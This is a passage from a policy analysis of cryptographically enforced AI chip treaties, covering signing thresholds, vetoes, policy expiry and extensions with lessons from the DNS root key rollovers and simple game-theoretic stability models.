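The dispute shows that a signing threshold in a chip treaty could make control look more international than it is. One country could probably have met the five-of-twelve threshold alone. A state reading a draft treaty should check which groups of signers a single government could command, and who generates the keys.

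### Delays and emergencies

ICANN intended to use the root's first KSK for about five years but used it for more than eight, from July 2010 to October 2018. It used the successor for exactly eight years.

The first delay came partly from late doubts about whether resolvers were ready. ICANN and VeriSign had planned to change the key in October 2017. In the months before, they began to receive signals about which keys some resolvers trusted. The signals made little sense, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026). Some resolvers reported keys that the root had never used, and others seemed to have the new key one day and only the old one the next, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address.

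ICANN and VeriSign postponed the change by a year. They used the time to contact software developers who had forgotten to add the new key, and operators who didn't seem to be using it. When the change took place on October 11, 2018, very little broke. APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, quotes ICANN as saying it had heard of only two internet providers with outages that the change might have caused.

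The postponement did little harm because the old key still worked. But if a treaty made each list of signers expire after five years, with no way to extend it, a similar delay could stop every chip.

The pandemic disrupted the next change. According to an ICANN timeline on NOG.fi, the site of a Finnish network operators' group, the outside custodians could not travel in 2020. Remote attendance replaced in-person ceremonies for a time, and normal ceremonies resumed in 2022. On April 7, 2020, PTI changed its policy to let it make signatures further ahead than usual if it had reason to fear that later ceremonies might not take place. PTI would keep the extra signatures and release them to VeriSign only as their dates approached.

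Signing early was a sensible fix, but it weakened the rule, because each early signature reduces how often anyone has to ask the officers to cooperate. PTI and VeriSign could agree to it quickly because both wanted the root to keep working. Treaty parties would find it harder to agree, since the party that most liked the current policy would gain most from producing a year's worth of signatures in advance. They would do better to settle on an emergency procedure before they need one.

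PTI generated a replacement key in April 2023 but abandoned it before use because the manufacturer had stopped supporting the HSMs, and the key would have been needed for longer than the hardware meant to protect it. PTI moved to a new vendor's devices and generated another key a year later. Treaty states would face the same problem several times, because AI chips and HSMs age on different schedules and a vendor may stop supporting a device at any time.

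### The key change of October 2026

IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* sets out the schedule for the latest change, in which a key called KSK-2024 replaces KSK-2017.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | PTI generates KSK-2024 |
| 11 January 2025 | KSK-2024 appears in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | KSK-2024 takes over the signing |
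| 11 January 2027 | PTI plans to revoke KSK-2017 |
| 22 March 2027 | PTI plans to remove KSK-2017 from the root zone |

The new key was therefore public in the root zone for 21 months before resolvers had to rely on it. Many resolvers learned it automatically. These resolvers trust a new key only if the current key has signed it and it is still in the root zone 30 days after they first see it. The wait makes a stolen old key less useful, because a thief who tries to introduce a false key has to keep up the deception for a month.

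A treaty chip could copy this by storing a new list of signers for 30 days before using it, and discarding the list if a quorum signs a cancellation in the meantime. This would protect a chip whose owner was honest, but an owner working with the thief could withhold the cancellation from the chip. A resolver is better protected because it regularly fetches fresh data from the root.

Wessels and Arends found that by July 2026, more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that send signals had the new key. Adoption had followed almost the same curve as in the previous key change, apart from a temporary dip in the earlier signals. They warned that from October 11, any resolver that checks signatures but lacks the new key would fail to look up names.

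The switch took place at 14:00 UTC on October 11. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had gone to plan, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. ICANN said it was assessing reports of some affected systems and would keep monitoring the system and responding to problems.

About 3.5 per cent of signalling resolvers also still hold the key from 2010, which ICANN revoked in 2019. This does little harm if every copy of the private key has been destroyed, and PTI's policy is to destroy a retired key at each site. Treaty parties would have to trust each other to have destroyed every copy.

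The most useful lesson for chips is the long overlap between keys. The parties could include the next set of keys in every policy for a year or two before those keys take effect, so that a chip would already have them if an emergency forced an early change. IANA now aims to change its key every three years and to have each successor on standby for about two years beforehand. It has not yet achieved that schedule, as the last two changes came eight years apart.

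### Signatures prepared for more than one future

At each of the two ceremonies in early 2026, PTI made three sets of signatures instead of one. The first was for continuing the key change at its current stage, the second for backing out of it, and the third for prolonging the back-out. If the new key had caused trouble, VeriSign could have published the second set without waiting for the officers to meet again.

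Treaty parties could use the same method to guard against a faulty policy. When they meet to sign policy 12, they could also sign a policy 13 that repeats policy 11's rules, and keep it in reserve. If policy 12 proved faulty, they could release policy 13 without having to find a new quorum.

But a signed file works for anyone who obtains it. If policy 12 lowered the training cap, an operator could use a leaked copy of policy 13 to restore the higher one. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) records similar objections about the root. Critics worried that someone might replay old sets of signatures after newer ones had taken their place, and one called preparing several sets "cryptographic stockpiling". ICANN replied that this was existing practice with established controls, and that it would consider the concerns.

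The parties could encrypt the reserve policy and split the decryption key so that, say, three of the five parties could release it, even if signing it had taken four. Undoing a faulty policy would then be easier than passing a new one. But three parties could also bring back the old rules simply because they preferred them, so the reserve policy should expire after a few weeks.

### A slower change of algorithm

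ICANN plans to start a harder change in the second quarter of 2027, replacing the RSA signature algorithm with ECDSA, which uses elliptic curves and produces shorter signatures. The root has used RSA since 2010. Both kinds of KSK will be in the root zone for about two years, and the whole transition will take about three.

Much of the debate concerned the size of DNS replies, which ICANN wants to keep below 1,232 bytes. To make room for two sets of signatures, it will shorten VeriSign's RSA keys from 2,048 bits to 1,536. Critics pointed out that 1,536 bits is a nonstandard size and that the change weakens the keys. ICANN accepts that they will be weaker but says attackers will have only about 110 days to break each one. Treaty chips would not face this trade-off, because a few extra kilobytes are negligible in a firmware file.

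ICANN's security advisory committee asked why the overlap should last two years when resolvers need only 30 days to learn a key automatically. ICANN answered that some resolvers don't update automatically and depend on an administrator or a software release, which can take months or years. The committee also suggested ending the overlap once enough resolvers had reported the new key. ICANN declined because, in the previous key change, resolver reports showed use of the old key falling and then slowly rising again.

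Chips that sign reports with their own keys should give better data than anonymous resolvers, although chips in a warehouse or a secret data centre would still report nothing. If the parties made a change of algorithm depend on these reports, a state could delay the change by withholding reports from some of its chips. A fixed date would prevent this, but the parties would need to allow enough time for chips in storage.

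The new algorithm, ECDSA, will not protect the root against quantum computers, which could break it as well as RSA. On ICANN's schedule, the transition would end around 2030, about a year before the US deadline for moving its most important federal systems to quantum-resistant signatures. The root may then need to change algorithms again almost immediately.

### Where the comparison fails

PTI has a plan in case it loses the KSK completely. VeriSign would still have at least 33 days of signatures. PTI would create a new key within 48 hours and publish it, and resolver operators would have at least 30 days to install it. A resolver that missed the deadline would stop working until someone updated it.

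The plan works because the owner of a resolver can change its trust anchor. The owner can also turn off DNSSEC checking, which restores service but removes the protection. A guarantee processor can't allow either, because an owner who disliked the training cap could install a different key or turn off the check. If treaty parties lost too many keys to form a quorum, no administrator could enter a new key, and the chips would need new hardware.

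The same freedom limits ICANN's power. Reid described DNSSEC as an opt-in system, and if ICANN abused the key, operators could stop relying on the key. That makes it easier for other governments to tolerate a root key held in the United States. A state whose AI chips accepted policy updates signed with a foreign key could not opt out in this way, so it would need far more say over the signatures.

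Everyone in the room also wants the ceremony to succeed, and PTI runs background checks on the custodians. The sixteen clean audits are evidence of how the procedure handles carelessness and petty corruption among people who mean to cooperate. They can't show how it would stand up to a participant who had an intelligence service's help, a reason to sabotage the result and a government that would reward the sabotage.

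Failures also come to light differently. When a resolver lacks the right key, its users can't reach websites and soon complain, which is how ICANN learns where to help. A chip that wrongly accepted a looser policy would work better for its owner, who would have a strong reason not to report the error.

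## Should any party be able to veto a new policy?

A party to a chip treaty will sometimes want to prevent a signature, unlike the people who attend PTI's key ceremonies, who all want one. The treaty has to settle whether a single party can block a new policy by withholding its signature, a power called a *veto*. Every party has a veto under a 5-of-5 rule, and none does under a 4-of-5 rule. Aarne and Petrie think giving every signer a veto is simple and probably workable, provided there are only a few signers and each is a major state or bloc.

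### The case for a veto

The argument for a veto is that, without one, a quorum of the other parties could write a policy that throttles a state's chips. No test can certify a policy as neutral, so a promise of fair rules offers little protection. A major state will therefore refuse to join unless it can block new policies itself.

A quorum could adopt a policy that harms one party without naming it. Suppose party C's chips are slow, so its developers have to link more of them for a large training run. A limit on the number of chips in a cluster would look like an ordinary safety rule but would hurt C most. If updates are compulsory, C can't avoid the limit by keeping the old policy.

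The other parties would also have to want to throttle C. Under a 4-of-5 rule, all four would have to sign, including any that worried about being the next target. An attack on one party is therefore unlikely while the others distrust each other, but much more likely if they are allies.

There is probably no adequate test of whether a policy is neutral. The parties could calculate how much training each of them would still be able to do under it, and reject a policy that cut one party's total by a far larger percentage than the others'. But they would have to rely on each party's declared stock of chips, and even a cap on training proposed in good faith might fail the test. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would not affect a state whose largest run is 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would greatly restrict one that is planning a run of 10²⁷. Whether that is unfair is a political question that a calculation can't settle.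 A state can still limit its losses without a test, for example by insisting on a fixed range for the cap.

The founding of the United Nations somewhat supports the claim that major states will insist on a veto. The American Historical Association doubted that any of the five leading powers would have ratified a Charter that let the Security Council impose sanctions on them against their will. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) describes extensive debate over whether there should be a veto, what it should cover and who should have it. According to EBSCO, Stalin accepted at Yalta that no state could veto procedural questions, and the leaders agreed that a party to a dispute would sometimes have to abstain. A permanent member can also abstain without blocking a decision. A 5-of-5 signing rule is stricter, because a party can block an update just by not responding.

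Recent agreements between the United States and China give neither country any power over the other's chips, so they offer little evidence of what either would demand. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, their leaders agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work.

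A major state that insists on being able to block new policies may not need a formal veto. Under a 4-of-5 threshold, two refusals block an update, so the state needs only one dependable ally among the other parties. A state without such an ally has the most reason to demand unanimity.

### What a veto costs

Aarne and Petrie warn that when every party must agree, the most risk-tolerant party determines how strict the rules can be, and that a larger group of signers is likely to include a more risk-tolerant party. This is true of proposals to tighten a policy, but the most cautious party decides whether a policy can be loosened.

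Suppose five parties' ideal caps are 3, 5, 10, 20 and 40 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each party will sign a change that moves the cap towards its ideal, but not one that moves the cap past that ideal. The table shows where the cap ends up after the parties make every change they can agree on.

| Rule | Cap if the first policy was loose (10²⁷ FLOP) | Cap if the first policy was strict (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
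| 3 of 5 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 of 5 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 of 5 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ |

When three of the five parties can approve a change, they arrive at the middle party's ideal policy wherever they start. When all five must approve, a loose first policy leads to a cap 13 times as high as a strict one does. Real parties would also trade concessions on other subjects, which would probably narrow the gap. Still, a veto protects the existing policy and the parties that prefer it, so a state needs to know which policy the chips will start with before it can judge a proposed veto.

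Delay is also a risk, because a fixed cap on computation becomes weaker as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if one party's refusal freezes a cap for two years, developers can then train models within the cap that would previously have taken nine times as much computation. The paper's authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. Their draft agreement requires only a small number of states to approve a change, so that the rules can change quickly.

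A veto is most dangerous when held by a state that has secretly escaped the rules. Suppose E's engineers find a firmware flaw that lets them run forbidden training without the guarantee processor detecting it, and the other parties find out. If E's chips still need a valid policy to keep running, an update that closes the flaw could bind them again. If E's chips no longer depend on updates, a patch won't help, and the others may want to loosen the policy on their own chips to keep up. Under a 5-of-5 threshold, E can block either update.

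Under 4 of 5, E would need a partner to block a policy. If the parties kept 5 of 5 but suspended the veto of any party accused of cheating, four of them could suspend the veto of a party that had merely objected. Letting four parties expel the fifth has the same weakness. The parties could also sign an encrypted reserve policy in advance that lifts the limits on everyone's chips. But if any three could release it, any three could end the treaty's limits whenever they liked.

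### Alternatives to a veto

Under a supermajority rule such as 4 of 5, a new policy can reach a state's chips without its consent. In return, the other states can act against one that is cheating or becoming too powerful. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept this if they were uncertain enough about which of them would be outvoted. That seems plausible for middle powers, but less so for the United States and China, because each can guess that the other would try to outvote it.

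Most smaller states are unlikely to be offered their own veto, so they would gain from sharing one as a bloc. But a member outvoted within the bloc would have no further say, and the major powers would have one more party to persuade. If each party signs with probability 0.9, independently of the others, adding a fourth veto to a group of three lowers the chance that an update passes from 73 to 66 per cent. Scher and colleagues offer states outside the governing council less than a shared veto. The council may invite some of them to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they don't vote.

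Another approach is to let a majority decide, but only within numerical limits that the chips can check. For example, code that no policy can replace might reject any cap below 10²⁵ FLOP, so that each state would know how far its rivals could lower the cap. But the parties would give up the ability to respond to dangers they hadn't foreseen. At the rate Scher and his co-authors cite, after four years a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what had taken about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. If such runs turned out to be dangerous, the parties could not forbid them without replacing the chips.

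A ratchet, under which later policies can only loosen the rules, may not need any special mechanism. Aarne and Petrie point out that optional updates have nearly the same effect, because owners will install only the ones that benefit them. With optional updates, though, nobody can make owners fix a security flaw or accept a new kind of control.

They describe one situation in which this might be acceptable. After a major AI accident, governments might agree that the danger was real without knowing how far it extended. The first policy could then forbid all computations above a moderate size, and later ones could add exceptions for particular work. The restricted chips would go first to data centres that only run approved models. Research would move onto them gradually, after a general pause. But better algorithms could eventually make computations below the original limit dangerous, and the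 parties could never withdraw an exception they regretted. If each party also had a veto, the most cautious one would decide which exceptions were added.

Delegating to a technical body is mainly a way to act faster. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets up a technical secretariat that proposes changes to definitions and safeguard protocols, including those for verifying how chips are used. A council of 15 states then has 24 hours to reach consensus. If it doesn't, a majority of the members present and voting can adopt the change. At least ten members must take part, so six votes could be enough. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. However, any single party can block changes to the purpose of an article or to the voting procedure.

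The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose keeps the technical body but restores the veto. Its council initially consists of the United States and China, which decide by consensus. Either country can overrule the technical body. Both drafts let the head of that body change training thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

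Neither draft relies on chips to carry out these decisions, so a state that disagreed could still refuse to comply, at the risk of sanctions or worse. Delegation would be riskier for a state if its chips accepted the technical body's signature automatically. The parties could limit that risk by giving the body a key that can change only a few numbers, and only for 30 days. The chips would also have to reject a second emergency change until a full quorum had signed a new policy. Otherwise, whoever controlled the body could keep renewing its temporary rules forever.

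### A veto over AI development itself

Some people may see a veto as an advantage. Aarne and Petrie discuss the view that frontier AI development should go ahead only with the consent of all major stakeholders, because it could affect everyone and might threaten humanity's survival. A veto could also help a lagging state if it let that state block the leader's largest training runs, since the state could then press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

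They expect states to use such a veto rarely, since the threat alone would give them leverage. They compare it to *mutual assured AI malfunction*, an idea proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which states deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Threatening to withhold a signature is much less dangerous than threatening a cyberattack or an air strike. Petrie and colleagues mention joint approval of large training runs as an option if milder measures fail to defuse an AI race.

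The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a veto of this kind, but it relies on inspectors instead of cryptographic keys. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may withhold it. The draft normally bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

The consent argument is incomplete because it requires consent for going ahead but not for holding back. If one government blocks a model that would have sped up medical research, patients in other countries are also harmed, without having agreed to the delay. This imbalance is easier to defend if a training run could cause an irreversible disaster, since the parties can usually end a delay. People who think such a disaster is very unlikely have little reason to accept the imbalance.

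A leading state would have to agree to give its rivals the leverage that comes with a veto. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer a narrower promise, such as not developing technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, because it would let them keep most of their lead. Lagging states may want to press for a veto early, while they still have enough economic and military power to bargain. A state could also use its veto to win concessions unrelated to AI. Wu notes that China restricted rare earth exports in response to US tariffs. A state that could block its rival's AI research could use that power in a similar way during a trade dispute.

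A veto over development would be most practical if the parties could separate research from everyday use, so that a refusal stopped new models without shutting down the hospitals and banks that rely on existing ones. The separation would be incomplete, however, because chips reserved for running finished models could still contribute to research. Aarne and Petrie observe elsewhere that a state with plenty of computing power could use existing models to search for better algorithms.

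### Does binding the chips make a treaty steadier?

A treaty is steady if neither side expects to gain by breaking it. Aarne and Petrie study this with a simple model of two rival blocs, each of which can keep to the treaty or secretly defect and restart the AI race. Keeping to the treaty is worth 1 to each bloc, while losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Three other quantities matter:

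- U(W) is the value of winning the race.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both blocs.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first bloc to defect wins, provided that there is no catastrophe.

The expected value of defecting first is the product of the value of winning, the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance of winning. Cooperation therefore holds if

U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) · P(W|D) < 1.

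With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, the condition is 1.35 · P(W|D) < 1, so P(W|D) must stay below about 0.74. A bloc would need nearly three-to-one odds of winning before defecting made sense.

If a race is dangerous enough, even certain victory doesn't justify it. Setting P(W|D) to 1 shows that cooperation holds whatever the odds of winning once P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W). The report mistakenly prints this threshold as 1/U(W). With U(W) = 1.5, the printed formula gives 0.67, but the correct value is 0.33.

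The conclusion depends heavily on how much a bloc wants to win. The table gives the value that P(W|D) must stay below.

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 0.05 | P(doom) = 0.1 | P(doom) = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

In the bottom row every limit is below one half, so a bloc would defect even if moving first gave it no advantage. The model's estimate of treaty stability is probably also too high, because most governments would rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe that destroys both sides. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the main example falls from 0.74 to 0.68.

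A bloc that is already ahead may not want to sign. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race. With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, racing is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than the treaty. It would join if it thought P(doom) was above 0.17, or if the other bloc offered enough concessions to make the treaty worth more than 1.08.

By the same arithmetic, a veto can both help and hurt. A bloc that fears hostile rules might value a treaty without a veto at only 0.8, which lowers its limit on P(W|D) from 0.74 to 0.59. A veto would remove that fear and restore the limit to 0.74. But it would also let a defector block repairs, which would prolong its lead and improve its chance of winning. If the veto raises P(W|D) from 0.65 to 0.80, the treaty fails either way, because 0.65 is above 0.59 and 0.80 is above 0.74. The treaty could then hold only if the parties made defection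 easier to detect or less rewarding.

Aarne and Petrie think that agreements that only require chips to report are likely to be more stable than agreements that have chips enforce a shared policy. If reports reveal a violation, the other bloc can abandon its own restraint immediately, which keeps the first defector's chance of winning close to one half. If the chips enforce the policy, the defector has already found a way around it, and its rival must find one too before it can catch up. A software flaw could put the rival much further behind by freeing huge numbers of the defector's chips at once.

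Binding the chips has advantages over a reporting agreement, which leaves both sides with unrestricted chips and able to begin a dangerous race as soon as the agreement collapses. A binding policy also stops a bloc from defecting until it finds a flaw, and the model doesn't include how hard that might be. If flaws were very rare, binding chips could be the more stable choice even though each escape would do more damage. Aarne and Petrie accept that binding would also be more stable if a short violation could bring decisive victory before anyone responded. With reports arriving almost in real time, the violator might have only hours, and in April 2025 they did not find victory that quick very plausible. Faster AI progress would weaken that judgement.

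Their model also leaves out time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in frontier development during which both countries keep adding computing power. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier. In Gan's main example, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and deterring a secret project then takes more monitoring than cooperation is worth.

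Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, still far short of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes in Plan A. The dates are only illustrative, since Gan assumes the national payoffs and much else. But if the general result is right, the parties to a long pause will have to improve its terms along the way, and a veto would let any one of them block the changes.

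In Gan's model, a country that discovers a secret project responds by restarting its own development. Under a reporting agreement, no other state can change what that country's chips are allowed to do, so it could still restart and has little need for a veto. If a jointly signed policy binds its chips, it can't restart until a quorum releases them, and if all five states must sign, the defector can block the release. States that want binding policies would probably do better to require four of five signatures and set a fixed range for the training cap. The range would protect each state from extreme caps, and a lone defector couldn't block a corrective policy. The United States or China might still refuse to sign the agreement unless it had a dependable ally among the other four to help it block policies.

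## What chips do when a party refuses to sign

When refusals block a new policy, the chips keep running under the current one until it expires. They then follow a default that the parties chose when they designed the chips. The chips can stop, continue under the old policy, or fall back to a *baseline policy*, a restrictive set of rules stored permanently in each guarantee processor.

Policies expire because, as Petrie and colleagues note, a chip's owner could block any message telling it to stop. A permission that runs out is therefore the only reliable remote off-switch. But the chip responds the same way whether a government withheld its signature or a courier missed a flight. Petrie suggests making off-switch licences last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. A three-month policy leaves more time for delays, unless disputes between the parties use it up.

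### Who gains from each default

If the chips stop, the party that can best do without them gains bargaining power. Epoch AI counts about 17 frontier AI chips elsewhere for each one attributed to China, so a worldwide shutdown would idle far more chips outside China than inside it. Chip counts are only a rough guide to the damage, because a small country whose hospitals depend on AI might suffer more than a large one that mainly uses it for research.

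Some people would welcome a shutdown. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to halt training runs above a threshold, with offline licensing as one of its mechanisms. A government that wanted such a pause could get one by refusing to renew licenses, and would have little reason to compromise.

If the chips keep following the old policy, the party that prefers that policy benefits. Suppose the cap on training runs is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, A and B want to lower it to 5 × 10²⁵, and C is happy with the current cap. C can keep it in place by refusing to sign. This default also makes the expiry date meaningless, so a treaty meant to make updates compulsory can't let old policies continue automatically.

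A baseline policy spreads the losses differently. If it permits everyday use of existing models but not large training runs, a state with a big research programme loses far more from a refusal than other states do.

### Extending a policy without changing it

In FlexHEG's basic configuration, as Aarne and Petrie describe it, every party must sign any change to the rules, and each policy has a *lifetime* of about three months. A smaller group, such as a majority, can sign a *lifetime extension*, which keeps the current policy valid for longer without altering it. The extension is meant to stop one party from using the policy's expiry as leverage over everyone's chips when talks on a new policy fail.

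Let *e* be the number of signatures an extension needs. With three parties, the choices are as follows.

| *e* | Who can extend the old policy | Who can shut the chips down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one party | All three together |
| 2 | Any two parties | Any two parties |
| 3 | All three together | Any one party |

With *e* = 1, a shutdown is very unlikely, but any party that prefers the old rules can keep them in force alone and in secret. With *e* = 3, no party can secretly extend the old rules, but any one party can shut down every chip under the treaty by refusing to sign. Even with *e* = 2, Aarne and Petrie point out, any two parties can refuse together and make demands of the third.

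More generally, any *e* of the *n* parties can extend a policy, and any *n* − *e* + 1 can stop an extension. As with the threshold for new policies, raising *e* makes a secret extension harder but a shutdown easier.

The right value of *e* also depends on *m*, the number of signatures a new policy needs. If *m* of the *n* parties sign a new policy and *e* sign an extension of the old one, at least *m* + *e* − *n* parties must have signed both. Under a 4-of-5 rule, that is at least *e* − 1 parties.

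| *e* | Refusals that shut the chips down | Double signers needed to keep the old policy alive beside a new one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |

The zero in the top row hides a loophole. If four parties adopt a stricter policy and E votes against it, E can extend the old policy for its own chips without signing anything that contradicts its vote. The 4-of-5 rule would then bind only the parties that voted for the change.

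To withstand one misbehaving party of either kind, the treaty must ensure that a secret extension takes at least two double signers and a shutdown takes at least two refusals. Both *e* = 3 and *e* = 4 meet these conditions. If each party signs with probability 0.9, as assumed earlier, the chips stop at about 1 per cent of expiry dates with *e* = 3, 8 per cent with *e* = 4 and 41 per cent with *e* = 5. The true figures are probably higher, because parties only need an extension when they are already quarrelling. The risk of stoppage therefore favours *e* = 3 for most treaties.

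Not everyone would want shutdowns to be rare. Aarne and Petrie mention the view that the power to hold the system hostage could be useful, because a group of parties could use it to demand a fairer share of AI's benefits or higher safety standards. This is a reasonable argument for *e* = 4, but the parties could use the same leverage just as effectively for demands unrelated to AI.

### A dispute from day 0 to day 90

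In one example, three blocs use the basic configuration with *e* = 2 and a 90-day lifetime. Couriers need ten days to reach the data centres without a network connection.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Policy 7 takes effect, with a cap of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 25 | A reports evidence that runs above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP are dangerous and proposes policy 8 |
| 40 | A and B sign policy 8; C refuses, because it is planning a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
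| 55 | C signs a 90-day extension of policy 7; A and B decline to add a second signature, hoping that the threat of a shutdown will move C |
| 70 | Banks and hospitals in B ask their government whether their chips will still work in three weeks |
| 78 | B and C sign a 30-day extension instead |
| 80 | The couriers leave |
| 90 | Policy 7 would have expired, but it now runs to day 120 |

C keeps the cap it wanted for at least another month, and A can't prevent it. B decided the outcome because it agreed with A about the danger but had more to lose from a shutdown. B chose a short extension, which kept some pressure on C because the three governments must decide again by about day 110.

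With *e* = 1, C could have extended policy 7 on day 40 and stopped negotiating. With *e* = 3, A could have held out, leaving C to guess whether A was really willing to stop its own chips too.

Each side has a reason to wait until day 80, the real deadline, in the hope that the other will give way. Petrie and colleagues discuss a related problem with voluntary commitments that chip owners make for a fixed period. They suggest that owners renew these commitments some time before they expire, so that others have warning if someone plans to back out. A treaty could likewise require the parties to announce by day 60 whether they would sign an extension. This would give the others time to plan for an announced refusal, though a government could still promise to sign and then break its word on day 79.

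In the basic configuration, B and C can extend policy 7 every month for years. The chips could enforce a limit, say two extensions for each policy. A deadlock would then end in a shutdown instead of a permanent freeze, which would bring back the hostage problem later.

### When the refusing party has already escaped

Suppose C's engineers have found a way to run their chips without a valid policy. If an extension needs all three signatures, C can refuse to sign, and on day 90 the chips in A and B will stop while C's keep running. Aarne and Petrie consider this case particularly dangerous, because a state that already had an advantage would be using the treaty to increase it. A and B might not recognise the refusal as an attack, since a state with an honest objection would also refuse. C could also demand concessions in exchange for its signature every three months, without revealing that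 its own chips no longer needed the extension.

With *e* = 2, A and B can keep each other's chips running. They are still worse off than C, because they remain bound by a policy that they can't loosen without C's signature, but their chips can still serve hospitals, banks and whatever research the policy allows. In general, the chips keep running as long as no more than *n* − *e* parties have escaped and refuse to sign. If three of five signatures are required, the limit is two parties.

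Shorter policy lifetimes make this abuse worse. If policies last a month, an escaped state can stop its rivals' chips within a month of finding the flaw, leaving them little time to notice it. But short lifetimes also let the parties get an urgent repair onto every chip quickly. A low extension threshold lets them keep short lifetimes without allowing one state to stop the others' chips.

### Signing new rules while extending the old ones

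A party can also abuse the scheme by signing too much. For example, all three parties might agree to the lower cap in policy 8, and C might then secretly sign an extension of policy 7 for a hidden data centre. This works only if the chips there have never installed policy 8, because their counters would stop them from going back to policy 7. With *e* = 1, the chips keep enforcing the old cap for as long as C continues to sign extensions.

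A hidden site could be large enough for this to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. At the earlier rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, 9,000 chips would need about 320 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. C would have to sign three or four secret 90-day extensions. A limit of two extensions would end policy 7 after at most 270 days, before that run could finish, but C could still complete one of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

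Raising *e* forces C to find accomplices. The parties could also require independent witnesses to sign and publish every extension, as they could for policies, so that a secret extension would not work. Aarne and Petrie suggest a third remedy, in which chips report remotely which version they have installed. Once a chip has proved that it runs policy 8, its rollback protection prevents it from returning to policy 7.

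Reports don't cover chips that a state runs in secret after declaring them lost, which Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". Current records leave a lot of room for this. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its count to the companies that own them, and between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Most of these predate any treaty and have no guarantee processor, so a state that wanted to cheat soon after signing might not need to tamper with treaty chips.

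Strict bookkeeping would help with newer chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require each country to update its register of chip clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed, so a state can't write off 5,000 chips as defective and keep using them. A treaty could treat missing chips the same way, by deducting them from the number a state may own. A state would then gain nothing by falsely reporting chips as missing unless the hidden chips were worth more than the ones it gave up.

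Aarne and Petrie propose refusing operating licences to the missing devices, which would also reassure everyone if the loss was genuine. Extensions could do this without a separate licence for each chip. Each extension would carry a list of missing serial numbers, and any chip whose number was on the list would stop. At 16 bytes a number, a list of 10,000 chips takes 160 kilobytes.

Such a list works against thieves and smugglers, who depend on extensions that honest parties have signed, but not against a state that can sign an extension alone, because that state will leave its hidden chips off the list. The list therefore doesn't replace a higher *e*. A quorum could also attack a party by listing chips that aren't missing. Petrie and colleagues note that a state can show it issued a licence of this kind by producing it, but has much more trouble showing that it didn't.

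### What a baseline policy could allow

A baseline policy would make a refusal less damaging. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights because it guarantees certain kinds of computation that no later policy can take away. They think the parties might not need lifetime extensions if the baseline covered most ordinary uses. States might also be more willing to accept a voting rule without a veto, since a state that disliked a new policy could let its chips revert to the baseline. But they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

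Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of computation that a baseline could permit. The first is any computation on a cluster too small to be dangerous, provided that the guarantee processors can confirm the cluster's size and its limited connection to the outside. The second is any workload that the authorities have signed as safe, such as running a specific model with specific safeguards or a common scientific simulation. Chips that only serve finished models could then always operate under the baseline, and only researchers would need a current policy.

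The baseline level is hard to set. Petrie and Aarne explain that if the baseline permits too much, the parties lose much of their ability to govern the chips. If it permits too little, it hardly differs from a shutdown.

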